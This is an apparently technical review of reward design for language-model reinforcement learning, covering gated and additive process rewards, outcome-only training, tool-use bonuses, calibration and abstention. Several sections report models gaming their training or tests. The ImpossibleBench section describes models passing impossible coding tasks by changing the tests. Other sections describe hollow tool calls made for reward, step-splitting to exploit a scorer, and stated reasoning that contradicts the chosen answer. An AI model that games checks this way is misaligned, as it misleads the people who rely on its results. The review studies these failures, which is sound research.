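The gated bonus helped a good deal on rotated or flipped documents, where the score rose from 62.6 to 71.1, and on three other tests. It lowered the score on the other seven. Dong and colleagues also read individual attempts and found that the model with the gated bonus often gave its answer before it used the tool, so the zoom couldn't have informed the answer in those cases.

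The ungated reward did no better when the model had to learn tool use and answering together. Dong and colleagues observed that models trained this way often reverted to reasoning in text alone. The FaithEyes result therefore does not generalise to every additive tool reward. Teaching the two skills in separate stages did work.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller gated bonus of 0.1 for a correct answer with a tool call. Throughout training, the researchers tested each model with and without the tool, and counted the questions it got right only with the tool and those it got right only without it. The bonus raised both counts for Qwen2.5-VL, which had learned to call the tool more often on all kinds of questions, including those it could already answer. The bonus made little difference to Qwen3-VL, a newer model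 that had learned to zoom before the experiment began.

Most of the improvement in these models was unrelated to the tool. Ma and colleagues estimate that changes in the effect of tool access accounted for 30% of the total change in Qwen2.5-VL's performance and 22% in Qwen3-VL's. When tested without a tool, models trained without one did about as well as models trained with one. DeepEyes probably improved in the same way, which would explain why it gained so much from training but didn't need its crops.

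In *VTOOL-R1*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried process rewards for a model that edits images of charts and tables. When they penalised incorrect tool use, the model avoided the tools. When they rewarded successful calls, it made calls that looked right but contributed nothing to the reasoning. They went back to rewarding only the final answer. They describe these results briefly and don't say whether the process rewards depended on a correct answer, so this is evidence about tool bonuses in general more than about gating rewards on success.

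### Tool use in attempts that fail

Few of these experiments examined how models use their tools when they get the answer wrong. Ma and colleagues did so for a Qwen2.5-VL model trained only on correct answers. Among the questions the model failed without the tool both before and after training, it also failed 370 with the tool available. It never called the tool in 271 of these attempts. Two of the researchers labelled a random 100 of those 271 and all 99 attempts that included a call.

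| Failed attempts | Number labelled | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No tool call | 100 | 82 should have used the tool; 18 were not clearly missed chances |
| Tool call | 99 | 52 cropped the wrong place; 37 had enough evidence in the crop but gave a wrong answer; 10 cropped the right place but the object was still hard to make out |

If the sample is representative, the model missed a clear chance to look closer in about 220 of the 370 failures (60%), which makes failing to look the most common fault on the questions it never learned to solve. The training had no process reward, so gating did not cause this fault, but a gated bonus would do little to correct it on questions where correct answers are so rare.

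The 99 attempts with a call also show how much good process a gate can discard. In 47 of them, the model cropped the right part of the image, which a reward for good cropping is supposed to encourage. An additive reward would have credited those 47 crops but not the 52 that missed, while a gated reward would have credited none of the 99.

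## Measurements of reasoning in models' right and wrong answers

Models trained only on outcome rewards provide useful evidence about gated rewards, because both kinds of reward give a failed attempt zero however good its reasoning. They are also much more common than models trained with gated rewards.

The match is not exact, because gated bonuses raise the group average. GRPO largely cancels the effect on failures by dividing by the standard deviation, but Dr. GRPO omits that division. For example, two successes in a group of four might earn 1.8 and 1.2 with the gate, or 1 each without it. Dr. GRPO would then give each failure an advantage of −0.75 with the gate and −0.50 without it, so the gate increases the penalty by half. The successes also earn different rewards, so any habits that carry over from them to failures could differ too.

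### Flawed reasoning behind right answers

A model's accuracy is a poor measure of how often its right answers rest on flawed reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had people check a 70-billion-parameter model's solutions to grade-school math problems. Their "trace error" is the share of right answers with at least one wrong step, so it excludes solutions with wrong answers.

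| Training | Trace error | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only, starting from a few examples in the prompt | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then outcome-only | 12.1% | 20.2% |
| Imitation of human solutions, then a learned reward model | 3.4% | 12.7% |

(The first three models took the most common of 96 answers, while the last used its reward model to choose.)

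The first two models were about equally accurate, but the first made reasoning errors nearly twice as often. The outcome reward may not have caused this difference, since adding outcome-only training after imitation barely changed the trace error, and Uesato and colleagues did not measure the first model before its training. The raters also disagreed a lot. For the first model, both found an error in 7.9% of right answers, and at least one did in 31.7%. The outcome-only training here used the filter from *STaR*, which discards failures, rather than a policy gradient.

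The reward model in the last row was trained only on final outcomes. Its predictions still agreed more closely with people's judgments of individual steps than with the outcomes, though this may be specific to the dataset.

With a policy gradient, the reasoning behind right answers does seem to become sounder. Wen and colleagues, whose theorem predicts this, measured it with a metric called CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning). Ordinary Pass@K is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts reaches the right answer. The new metric counts an attempt only if its reasoning is sound as well. If $D$ of $G$ attempts meet both conditions, then

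$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

With eight attempts, of which four are right and two of those are sound, Pass@2 is 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 46%.

Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome-based training. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the original model matched the trained one on Pass@K when given enough attempts, but it still scored lower on CoT-Pass@K even with 1,024 attempts. The training made less difference on two easier sets and none on a set with many physics problems.

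In their own training run, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose slowly from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but many of those answers still contained flaws. On hard questions, which the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, right answers increased faster than the share of them that had sound reasoning.

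An 8-billion-parameter judge model graded the reasoning. Judge models often miss flaws in solutions with right answers, so the true share of sound reasoning may be lower than reported. The metric also gives failed attempts zero even when their reasoning is careful, as a gated reward does, so it can't show whether failed attempts became more careful.

### Chess moves that contradict the analysis

In chess, a program can check the reasoning behind wrong moves as well as right ones. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models on 10,000 positions to write their analysis in a fixed layout. The model predicts how play would continue after each candidate move and gives the chance of winning, then chooses a move. They continued training with a reward for format and move quality, with or without an additive reward for analysis that agreed with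 the rules or a chess engine.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in chance of winning | Move agrees with the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen, then outcome-only | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen, then additive reward | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| Llama, fine-tuned only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| Llama, then outcome-only | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
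| Llama, then additive reward | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

These scores pool right and wrong moves, but they still show the minimum share of wrong moves that didn't agree with the model's analysis. After outcome-only training, the Llama model's move didn't agree with its analysis in 68.8% of positions, and it found the best move in 54.1%. Even if none of those best moves agreed with the analysis, the model must have played a wrong move that didn't agree in at least another 14.7% of positions, or at least 32% of its wrong moves.

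Outcome-only training must have made the Llama model's reasoning in failed attempts less consistent. Before this training, the model's move failed to agree with its analysis in only 2.2% of positions. Even if the trained model got all of those positions wrong, they would make up less than 5% of its errors. After training, the rate on the positions it got wrong was at least 32%. The positions are the same, so their difficulty can't explain the increase. With the additive reward, at most 3.3% of wrong moves failed to agree with the analysis.

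The reasoning behind right moves got worse too. By the same arithmetic, at least 42% of the Llama model's right moves did not agree with its analysis. A gated reward would have encouraged agreement in those cases, but the experiment didn't test one, so it can't show whether any improvement would have carried over to wrong moves.

Part of the decline comes from missing analysis rather than false analysis. The scoring counts a missing estimate as an error of 100 points, the maximum. After outcome-only training, a 4-billion-parameter model had an error of 100 points and 0% agreement, probably because it had stopped giving usable estimates, which the reward did not require.

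The analysis that remained in the outcome-only model's reasoning had less influence on its choice of move. Kim, Wang and colleagues changed the chances of winning that the models had written for candidate moves, so that the moves ranked differently, then had the models finish. The final move changed in 93.6% of positions for the model with the additive reward, but in only 41.5% for the outcome-only model. Many of the outcome-only model's estimates therefore had no effect on the move it chose.

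In the same comparison on grade-school mathematics, outcome-only training raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of final answers that matched the conclusion of the reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The share of correct arithmetic steps rose only from 63.8% to 65.8%. If right answers contain fewer arithmetic errors than wrong ones, the higher accuracy alone should have raised that share, so the arithmetic may have become worse in either the right answers or the wrong ones.

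An outcome reward does not always have this effect. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a 7-billion-parameter chess model on different kinds of examples before reinforcement learning. When the examples gave only the best move, the model later wrote reasoning inconsistent with its moves. When the examples gave a sequence of best moves, the model played about as well and its reasoning matched its moves. Reinforcement learning also reduced hallucinations.

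### Longer wrong answers and early mistakes

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, as *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found on three datasets. Difficulty probably explains some of this, because hard problems need longer solutions and models fail them more often.

Problem difficulty can also distort comparisons over the course of training. Suppose a model fails equally often on medium and hard problems, and its wrong answers average 600 words on the medium ones and 1,000 on the hard ones, or 800 overall. If it then learns to solve the medium problems, the average length of its wrong answers rises to 1,000 words, even though its wrong answers to hard problems have not become longer.

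Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, avoided much of this problem by changing the training rule while keeping the model and the questions the same. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an outcome reward, once with ordinary GRPO and once with their own variant, Dr. GRPO. Ordinary GRPO divides updates by length, so it penalises each word of a long wrong answer less. Dr. GRPO removes that division. Wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, so ordinary GRPO had caused some of the extra length.

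The same fault may affect models trained with an older algorithm called PPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five widely used open-source versions, and all five divided by length even though PPO's formula does not.

It is unclear how much this bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO, where the updates from right and wrong answers roughly balance, and a stronger effect in a later method called GSPO. On 100 grade-school problems, *R²PO* (2026) found that early GRPO training left right answers at an average of 212 tokens and lengthened wrong answers, which are few on these problems, by only about 5%, from 281 to 295 tokens.

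The extra length also comes from early mistakes within an attempt. When *Re²* (2026) compared attempts at the same problem, the longer ones usually contained an early mistake, such as a wrong approach. The researchers then cut off wrong answers after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the text and had models continue from there. For most of the wrong answers, continuing from just the first 20% significantly lowered the chance of success.

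If most failures go wrong this early, much of the reasoning in a typical failure comes after the first serious mistake, and a gate discards fewer good steps than it would if mistakes came late. But a lower chance of success doesn't prove that a step was invalid. A model can take valid steps in an approach that doesn't work, and a process score might reasonably give them some credit. Programming may also differ from mathematics, since Fan and colleagues' judge rated the reasoning behind a third of failed programs flawless.

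### Confidence in wrong answers

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of models' wrong answers. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but a hedge was only a weak warning of error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones.

Models also rarely acknowledged missing information. Some questions left out context that the model needed, such as what the question referred to. Models attempted 471 answers to such questions but noted the gap or stated an assumption first in only 27.

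These figures come from finished models, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning reduced hedging. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before this training, but matched it less closely afterwards. The training rewarded more than correctness, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about outcome rewards.

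### Refusals and the incentive to guess

The evidence is clearer for questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, had a model rewrite competition problems to make them unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After outcome-only training on ordinary problems, all four models they tested refused fewer unanswerable questions. One model refused 30% of the questions in a human-written mathematics set before training and 8% afterwards. The questions were the same both times, so difficulty can't explain the fall.

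This agrees with the prediction that models come to admit failure less often. Every training problem had an answer, so a refusal always earned zero. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, most of the models learned to refuse.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary training | Mathematics, with 10% unanswerable | Factual, ordinary training | Factual, with 10% unanswerable |
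|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The table shows refusal rates on unanswerable questions. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by a few points or less, but three models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

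This remedy gave credit for a refusal only if the question was unanswerable, so a model that admitted it couldn't solve a hard but answerable problem got none.

Training may also fail if the puzzles are too hard at the start. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained small models on logic and algebra puzzles, half of them unanswerable, and rewarded the models for recognising the unanswerable ones. Ordinary GRPO still performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to groups in which every attempt fails, so they put a correct solution into each group.

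Evaluations, like training, can reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

A gated bonus makes guessing slightly more attractive than an outcome reward does. Suppose a guess has a 5% chance of being right, its reasoning would score 0.8, and the bonus weight is 0.5. The expected reward for guessing is 0.05 under the outcome reward and 0.07 under the gated one, while the reward for abstaining is zero under both.

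The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a probability $p$ of being right, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > t$$

With $t = 0.9$, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing at random no longer makes sense.

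### Programming tasks that no honest solution can pass

A programming task whose tests contradict its instructions is like an unanswerable question. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing benchmarks. They told models to follow the written description and, in the strictest version, to stop and explain if the tests were flawed. A model could pass only by getting around the description, for example by changing the tests, so *ImpossibleBench* counts every pass as cheating.

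The newest models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025 and several generations old by late 2026. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks based on real software projects but on 2.9% of shorter, self-contained ones. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the software-project tasks and Opus 4.1 on 50%. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

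These rates depended heavily on what the model was told. On the shorter tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with strict ones. On the software tasks, Zhong and colleagues also let models end an attempt by flagging the task for a person. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less.

For the two OpenAI models, then, much of the cheating seems to have come from having no accepted way to give up on a task. An outcome reward creates a similar situation in training, because giving up earns nothing and passing the tests earns full reward. But OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the exact rewards they use, so the benchmark can't show that outcome rewards caused the cheating. A gate would not prevent the cheating, because it opens whenever the tests pass, even if the model cheated to pass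 them.

### Habits that spread without a reward

The rival prediction holds only if habits spread from rewarded attempts to unrewarded ones. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found a clear case among easy problems. Problems that a model always solves give no signal under an outcome reward, yet answers to them grew longer during training. The researchers conclude that the model learned to use more reasoning words from hard problems, and that the habit spread because the same weights handle every problem.

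But the habit was useless on easy problems, so spreading alone doesn't favour good reasoning. A model could pick up bad habits on unsolvable problems in the same way, which would be the drift the second prediction allows.

Other habits spread too. The methods in *Correct, Concise and Complete* shortened right and wrong answers alike. Shi and colleagues used mathematics problems to teach models to admit ignorance by refusing to answer, and the refusals spread to factual questions, where Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 94%. But their training rewarded the refusals themselves, which a gated reward would not do.

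There is also some evidence that a model can learn to behave differently when it succeeds and when it fails. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a reward that favours short right answers and long wrong ones. Its right answers became shorter and its wrong answers longer. If the model had learned only a general tendency to write more or less, both should have changed in the same direction.

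Some of the divergence may come from a change in which problems the model failed. The researchers think such changes hid part of the effect, because newly solved problems no longer contributed long wrong answers. But those problems were probably easier than the other failed problems and had shorter wrong answers. Removing them would raise the average length of wrong answers even if the model answered the remaining problems as before. Comparing answers to problems the model failed both before and after training would settle the question.

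## Training experiments that give credit for sound reasoning in failed attempts

Developers can reward good habits in failed attempts directly, instead of relying on those habits to spread from successes. The ungated tool reward in FaithEyes credited working, helpful tool calls even when the answer was wrong, and other teams have tried something similar for written reasoning in mathematics. Most of them use a process reward model, so they risk scorer hacking. Their methods differ mainly in how much the scorer influences training.

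### Credit for the steps before the first error

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the scorer only to find the first wrong step in a failed solution. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), credits the text before that step but not the text after it. They first examined 3,000 wrong solutions from a training run. According to the scorer, 88% began with at least one sound step, and the sound opening made up 34% of the steps on average.

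To test whether these openings helped, they had the model continue from them on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. On eight problems, all 32 ordinary attempts failed but at least one continuation succeeded. On only one problem, every continuation failed but at least one ordinary attempt succeeded. However, the comparison favours the openings, because the model wrote 32 continuations from each one, or up to 1,024 per problem. A model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have a 91% chance of failing all 32 attempts, but a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024.

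In training, each word of a correct solution gets a credit of 1. In a wrong solution, each word of the sound opening gets 0.5 and the rest get 0. A word's advantage is its credit minus the group's average credit. The table shows the advantages for a hypothetical group of four solutions, in which the sound opening is a third of each wrong solution.

| Correct solutions in the group | Correct solution | Sound opening of a wrong solution | Rest of a wrong solution |
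|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| 1 | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −0.58 |
| 3 | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

Sound openings therefore become more likely on hard problems, where a gated reward would give them no credit, but they still become less likely on problems the model usually solves. For more capable models, Liu, Yu and colleagues recommend setting any negative advantage in the opening to zero.

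They compared VPPO with outcome-only training and with two other ways of crediting wrong solutions. The figures are average accuracies on eight mathematics tests.

| Treatment of a wrong solution | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit (GRPO) | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Average step score added to the reward | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Whole solution credited for its share of sound steps | 32.4% | 35.0% | 43.1% |
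| Credit only before the first error (VPPO) | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

The additive reward was a weak baseline because it gave the process score four times the weight of correctness. The version in the third row was an even weaker one. With the paper's printed constants, a wrong solution could earn at most 0.00005, so in any group with a success this version was practically the same as GRPO. It still scored 1.3 and 1.6 points below GRPO on the two base models. Those gaps must come from groups with no success or from chance, and VPPO's lead over GRPO is only about as large, at 1.4 to 1.9 points. But the lead appeared in all three models, and VPPO also raised the chance that at least one of 128 attempts at an AIME problem succeeds, from 53.3% to 59.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

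The drawback is that the scorer sometimes misplaces or misses the first error. On 1,700 wrong solutions whose first error was known, it identified the right step in 63.2%, stopped too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and found no error in the rest. A late stop rewards a mistake. Liu, Yu and colleagues consider an early stop harmless because it rewards only sound steps, but the sound steps after it then get the same penalty as the error.

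The model also learned to exploit the rule by splitting its work into more and smaller steps, so that more of the text came before the error. Withholding credit from the end of the opening, for a stretch as long as the question, greatly reduced this.

### Sparing careful failures without rewarding them

A more cautious approach removes the penalty from parts of a failed attempt without adding a reward. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that think at length and then write a short answer. Its method, TP-GRPO, uses a judge model to match the steps in the thinking with the steps in the wrong answer. The line of thought that the answer used keeps its ordinary penalty, and every other line gets an advantage of zero.

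The judge only has to recognise which ideas the answer used, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. A judge with 4 billion parameters led to almost the same accuracy as one with 32 billion (51.3% and 51.6%, averaged over four tests). But a step that a wrong answer used may still be correct. If a sound plan fails because of one arithmetic slip, the method penalises the whole plan, as He and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't penalise bad ideas that the model abandoned. A careful attempt that follows a single line of thought and fails gets no more credit than it would if rewards were gated on success.

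The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.2% after this training and 65.3% after GRPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.1% after this training and 49.6% after GRPO, but this training needed only 700 problems instead of 4,250. The method also changes how correct solutions earn credit, so these gains may have little to do with failures. When He and colleagues removed only the rule for wrong solutions, the smaller model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 25.6% to 22.3%. This drop is about one problem in 30, and the run without the rule was also shorter.

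Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, leave careful failures out of training altogether. Their filter, PROF, generates more attempts than it needs and keeps a balanced mix of right and wrong ones. Among the right ones it keeps those with the best process scores. One version, PROF-BOTH, keeps the wrong attempts with the worst scores, which drops lucky successes and careful failures alike. Another, PROF-POS, picks the wrong attempts at random. (The printed algorithm, read literally, makes PROF-BOTH keep the wrong attempts with the *best* scores. This contradicts the paper's own description and is probably a slip in the notation.)

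| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.9% | 37.2% | 23.6% |
| Process scores blended into the reward | 47.3% | 35.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF-POS (random failures) | 50.6% | 40.2% | 25.4% |
| PROF-BOTH (careful failures dropped) | 51.7% | 39.6% | 22.7% |

Dropping careful failures was better than choosing failures at random for one model and worse for the other two. For Llama it was worse than GRPO. The scorer was trained on the output of Qwen models, so it was probably less accurate at identifying Llama's careful failures. Ye and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from selecting good solutions from among the correct ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the reasoning behind correct answers, and it found flaws in 6% of them after PROF and 8% after GRPO. They did not repeat this check on wrong answers.

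### Using the scorer only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* turns the usual gate around. If a group of eight contains both right and wrong attempts, the training is ordinary GRPO, and a careful failure gets the same penalty as a careless one. The process scores count only if all eight attempts fail. The method then adds up the scores $r_{i,k}$ from each step $j$ to the end of attempt $i$, and compares the total with the average over all steps in the group:

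$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

A step therefore earns credit if good steps follow it. But with scores between 0 and 1, the sum also grows with the number of steps. The first of ten mediocre steps, each scoring 0.5, gets a total of 5.0, while the first of four good steps, each scoring 0.9, gets 3.6. So the rule may encourage padding on problems that the model can't solve.

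*VeriGate* reports improvements of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages of relative changes, so for the larger model, solving three of 30 AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy on the six tests rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. Dr. GRPO, which uses no scorer, reached 26.6% with the smaller model.

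When the researchers used the step scores on every group, the smaller model's average fell to 21.7%, below GRPO, so limiting the scorer to groups without a success helped. They also trained the model on 2,969 problems that it still failed in every attempt after a first round of GRPO. Its average accuracy was 24.7% with *VeriGate* and 14.9% with GRPO, so the model must have learned something useful from the ranking of failures.

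One of the paper's comparisons comes close to measuring the reasoning in failed attempts, because about 98% of the answers in it were wrong. A second scorer, not used in training, gave an average of 0.142 to the answers of the model trained with *VeriGate* and 0.033 to those of a model trained on the process score alone. The scorer used in training reversed that order, giving them 0.201 and 0.508. The model trained on the process score alone had apparently learned that scorer's quirks. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on outcomes, so it doesn't show whether giving credit for failed attempts made the reasoning in them better than it would have been with GRPO.

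### Ranking failures against one another

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) introduces PROGRS, a method that uses process scores in every group of attempts. It adds a multiple $\lambda$ of the process score to the ordinary outcome advantage. For wrong attempts, it first subtracts the average process score of the wrong attempts in the group, a step called centring, so that they gain nothing from process scores on average.

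Suppose a group has two successes and two failures, the failures score 0.9 and 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Both failures have an outcome advantage of −1. Centring turns their scores into +0.4 and −0.4, which are multiplied by $\lambda$ and added to the outcome advantage. The final advantage is −0.8 for the failure that scored 0.9 and −1.2 for the one that scored 0.1. If the whole group fails, the outcome advantages are zero, and training makes the higher-scoring failures more likely.

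Without centring, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 74.9% to 67.8%, slightly below the 68.4% from outcome-only training with the same number of attempts. The average length of answers to the 2025 AIME also grew from 1,157 tokens to 1,274. About nine in ten of those answers were wrong, so most of the extra length was probably in failed attempts.

In the paper's example of a fluent wrong proof, the model had to maximise

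$$\frac{wx + xy + yz}{w^2 + x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

for positive numbers. It assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 3/4, but the true maximum is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, or about 0.81. The proof was tidy and used plausible inequalities, and the scorer gave it 0.736. The wrong attempts in its group averaged 0.643, so centring cut the bonus to 0.093. That is a much smaller reward for a bad assumption, but still a reward. In a group with no success, training would make this proof more likely. Centring corrects a scorer that is too generous to all failures, but it can't help if the scorer ranks the wrong failures first.

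Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring leaves the expected update unchanged and only makes it less noisy, because the directions $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ average to zero. This explanation is wrong because the directions average to zero only over all attempts. The failures are selected by outcome, and their directions sum to $-\nabla q$, where $q$ is the chance of success. Subtracting the failures' average score $\mu$ therefore adds about $\lambda\mu\,\nabla q$ to the expected update, which pushes toward success as if correct answers earned a larger reward. They also tested subtracting the average over *all* attempts, which does leave the expected update about the same. In groups of four, that version scored 63.8% on MATH-500, compared with 74.1% for PROGRS, so less noise alone does not seem to account for the gain.

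PROGRS had a less consistent advantage over outcome-only training in a 7-billion-parameter model. It led on three of the six tests, but one of the outcome-only models beat it on the other three, including the 2023 AMC competition (66% to 57%).

### Starting from a failed attempt

A developer can also use failed attempts in training without scoring their reasoning. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) took 2,147 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. For each problem, they cut off one wrong attempt at a point from which the model still succeeded about half the time, then trained the model to continue from there, rewarding only correct answers.

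Average accuracy on five tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems from the beginning raised it only to 40.7%, because nearly every attempt succeeded.

The trained model was better than the original at recovering from mistakes. On a set of problems that it sometimes failed, starting from the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 points for the original model. But it made less use of good beginnings. Starting from the first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original model. The method needs no scorer, but it works only on problems that the model can solve, so it doesn't help with failed attempts at problems beyond the model's ability, which also get no credit under a gate.

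### Rewards for honest confidence

A model that is going to fail could at least say so. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence $q$ that its answer is right, as a number from 0 to 1. Their reward, called RLCR, subtracts a Brier score from the outcome reward. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one,

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

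A wrong answer earns −0.81 if the model was 90% confident and −0.01 if it was 10% confident. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the best policy is to report $q = p$, and the expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)p^2 = p^2$$

This increases with $p$, so the model also gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score would lack this property. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get a reward of 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get −0.19 on average. The model would get more reward by deliberately failing than by giving any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

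Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts spread over several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
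|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, outcome-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, outcome-only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

A model that claimed complete confidence in every answer, right or wrong, would have an error of 0.37 at 63% accuracy. The outcome-only model's confidence also distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. After RLCR, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, though on unfamiliar tasks the model still often gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. RLCR reduced accuracy by less than one point.

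The reward needs an answer key but no separate judge, and it gives a signal even when every attempt fails, because confident failures earn less than doubtful ones. It doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. When credit applies to the whole attempt, training makes all the reasoning in a doubtful failure more likely, whether or not it was careful. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea to confidence the model states while still reasoning.

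### Rewards for abstaining and confessing

*TruthRL* (2025) uses a simpler reward that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer in every group of sampled answers. The model kept abstaining at a meaningful rate during training, whereas with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, abstention quickly fell to almost nothing.

Penalizing wrong answers can make a model abstain too often. On average, answering earns more reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 50%. A model with a 40% chance should therefore abstain, although a group of eight real attempts would contain at least one success 98% of the time. If it abstains in all eight, every reward is zero and it learns nothing more about the problem. Developers could reduce this risk by lowering the penalty for wrong answers, but the model would then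 guess more.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, instead vary the credit for abstaining according to how much the model's attempts at the same question agree. Accuracy did not fall, but the method abstained better than the fixed three-level reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. Agreement is also an imperfect sign of knowledge, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

In December 2025 OpenAI described a way to reward a model for admitting failure without asking it to give up on the task. After answering, the model writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed the instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and that reward doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that guessed or cheated therefore loses no reward by admitting it, whereas under *TruthRL*'s rule it has to give up its chance of being right. The weakness is again the judge, which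 can't reliably reward honesty about a failure it doesn't detect. The model also can't confess a failure that it hasn't detected itself, and the method adds no reward for the reasoning in a failed answer.

### When a gate is still the better choice

The teams working on mathematics compared their methods with outcome-only training or other uses of process scores, not with a reward gated on success, so their results don't show that crediting careful but failed attempts is better than a gate. The results do show that adding process scores to the outcome reward is usually worse than ignoring them. Additive rewards did worse than outcome-only GRPO in all three models that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained and in all three that Ye and colleagues trained, though both teams gave the process score a heavy weight. For a developer choosing between a plain sum and a gate, the gate is probably better.

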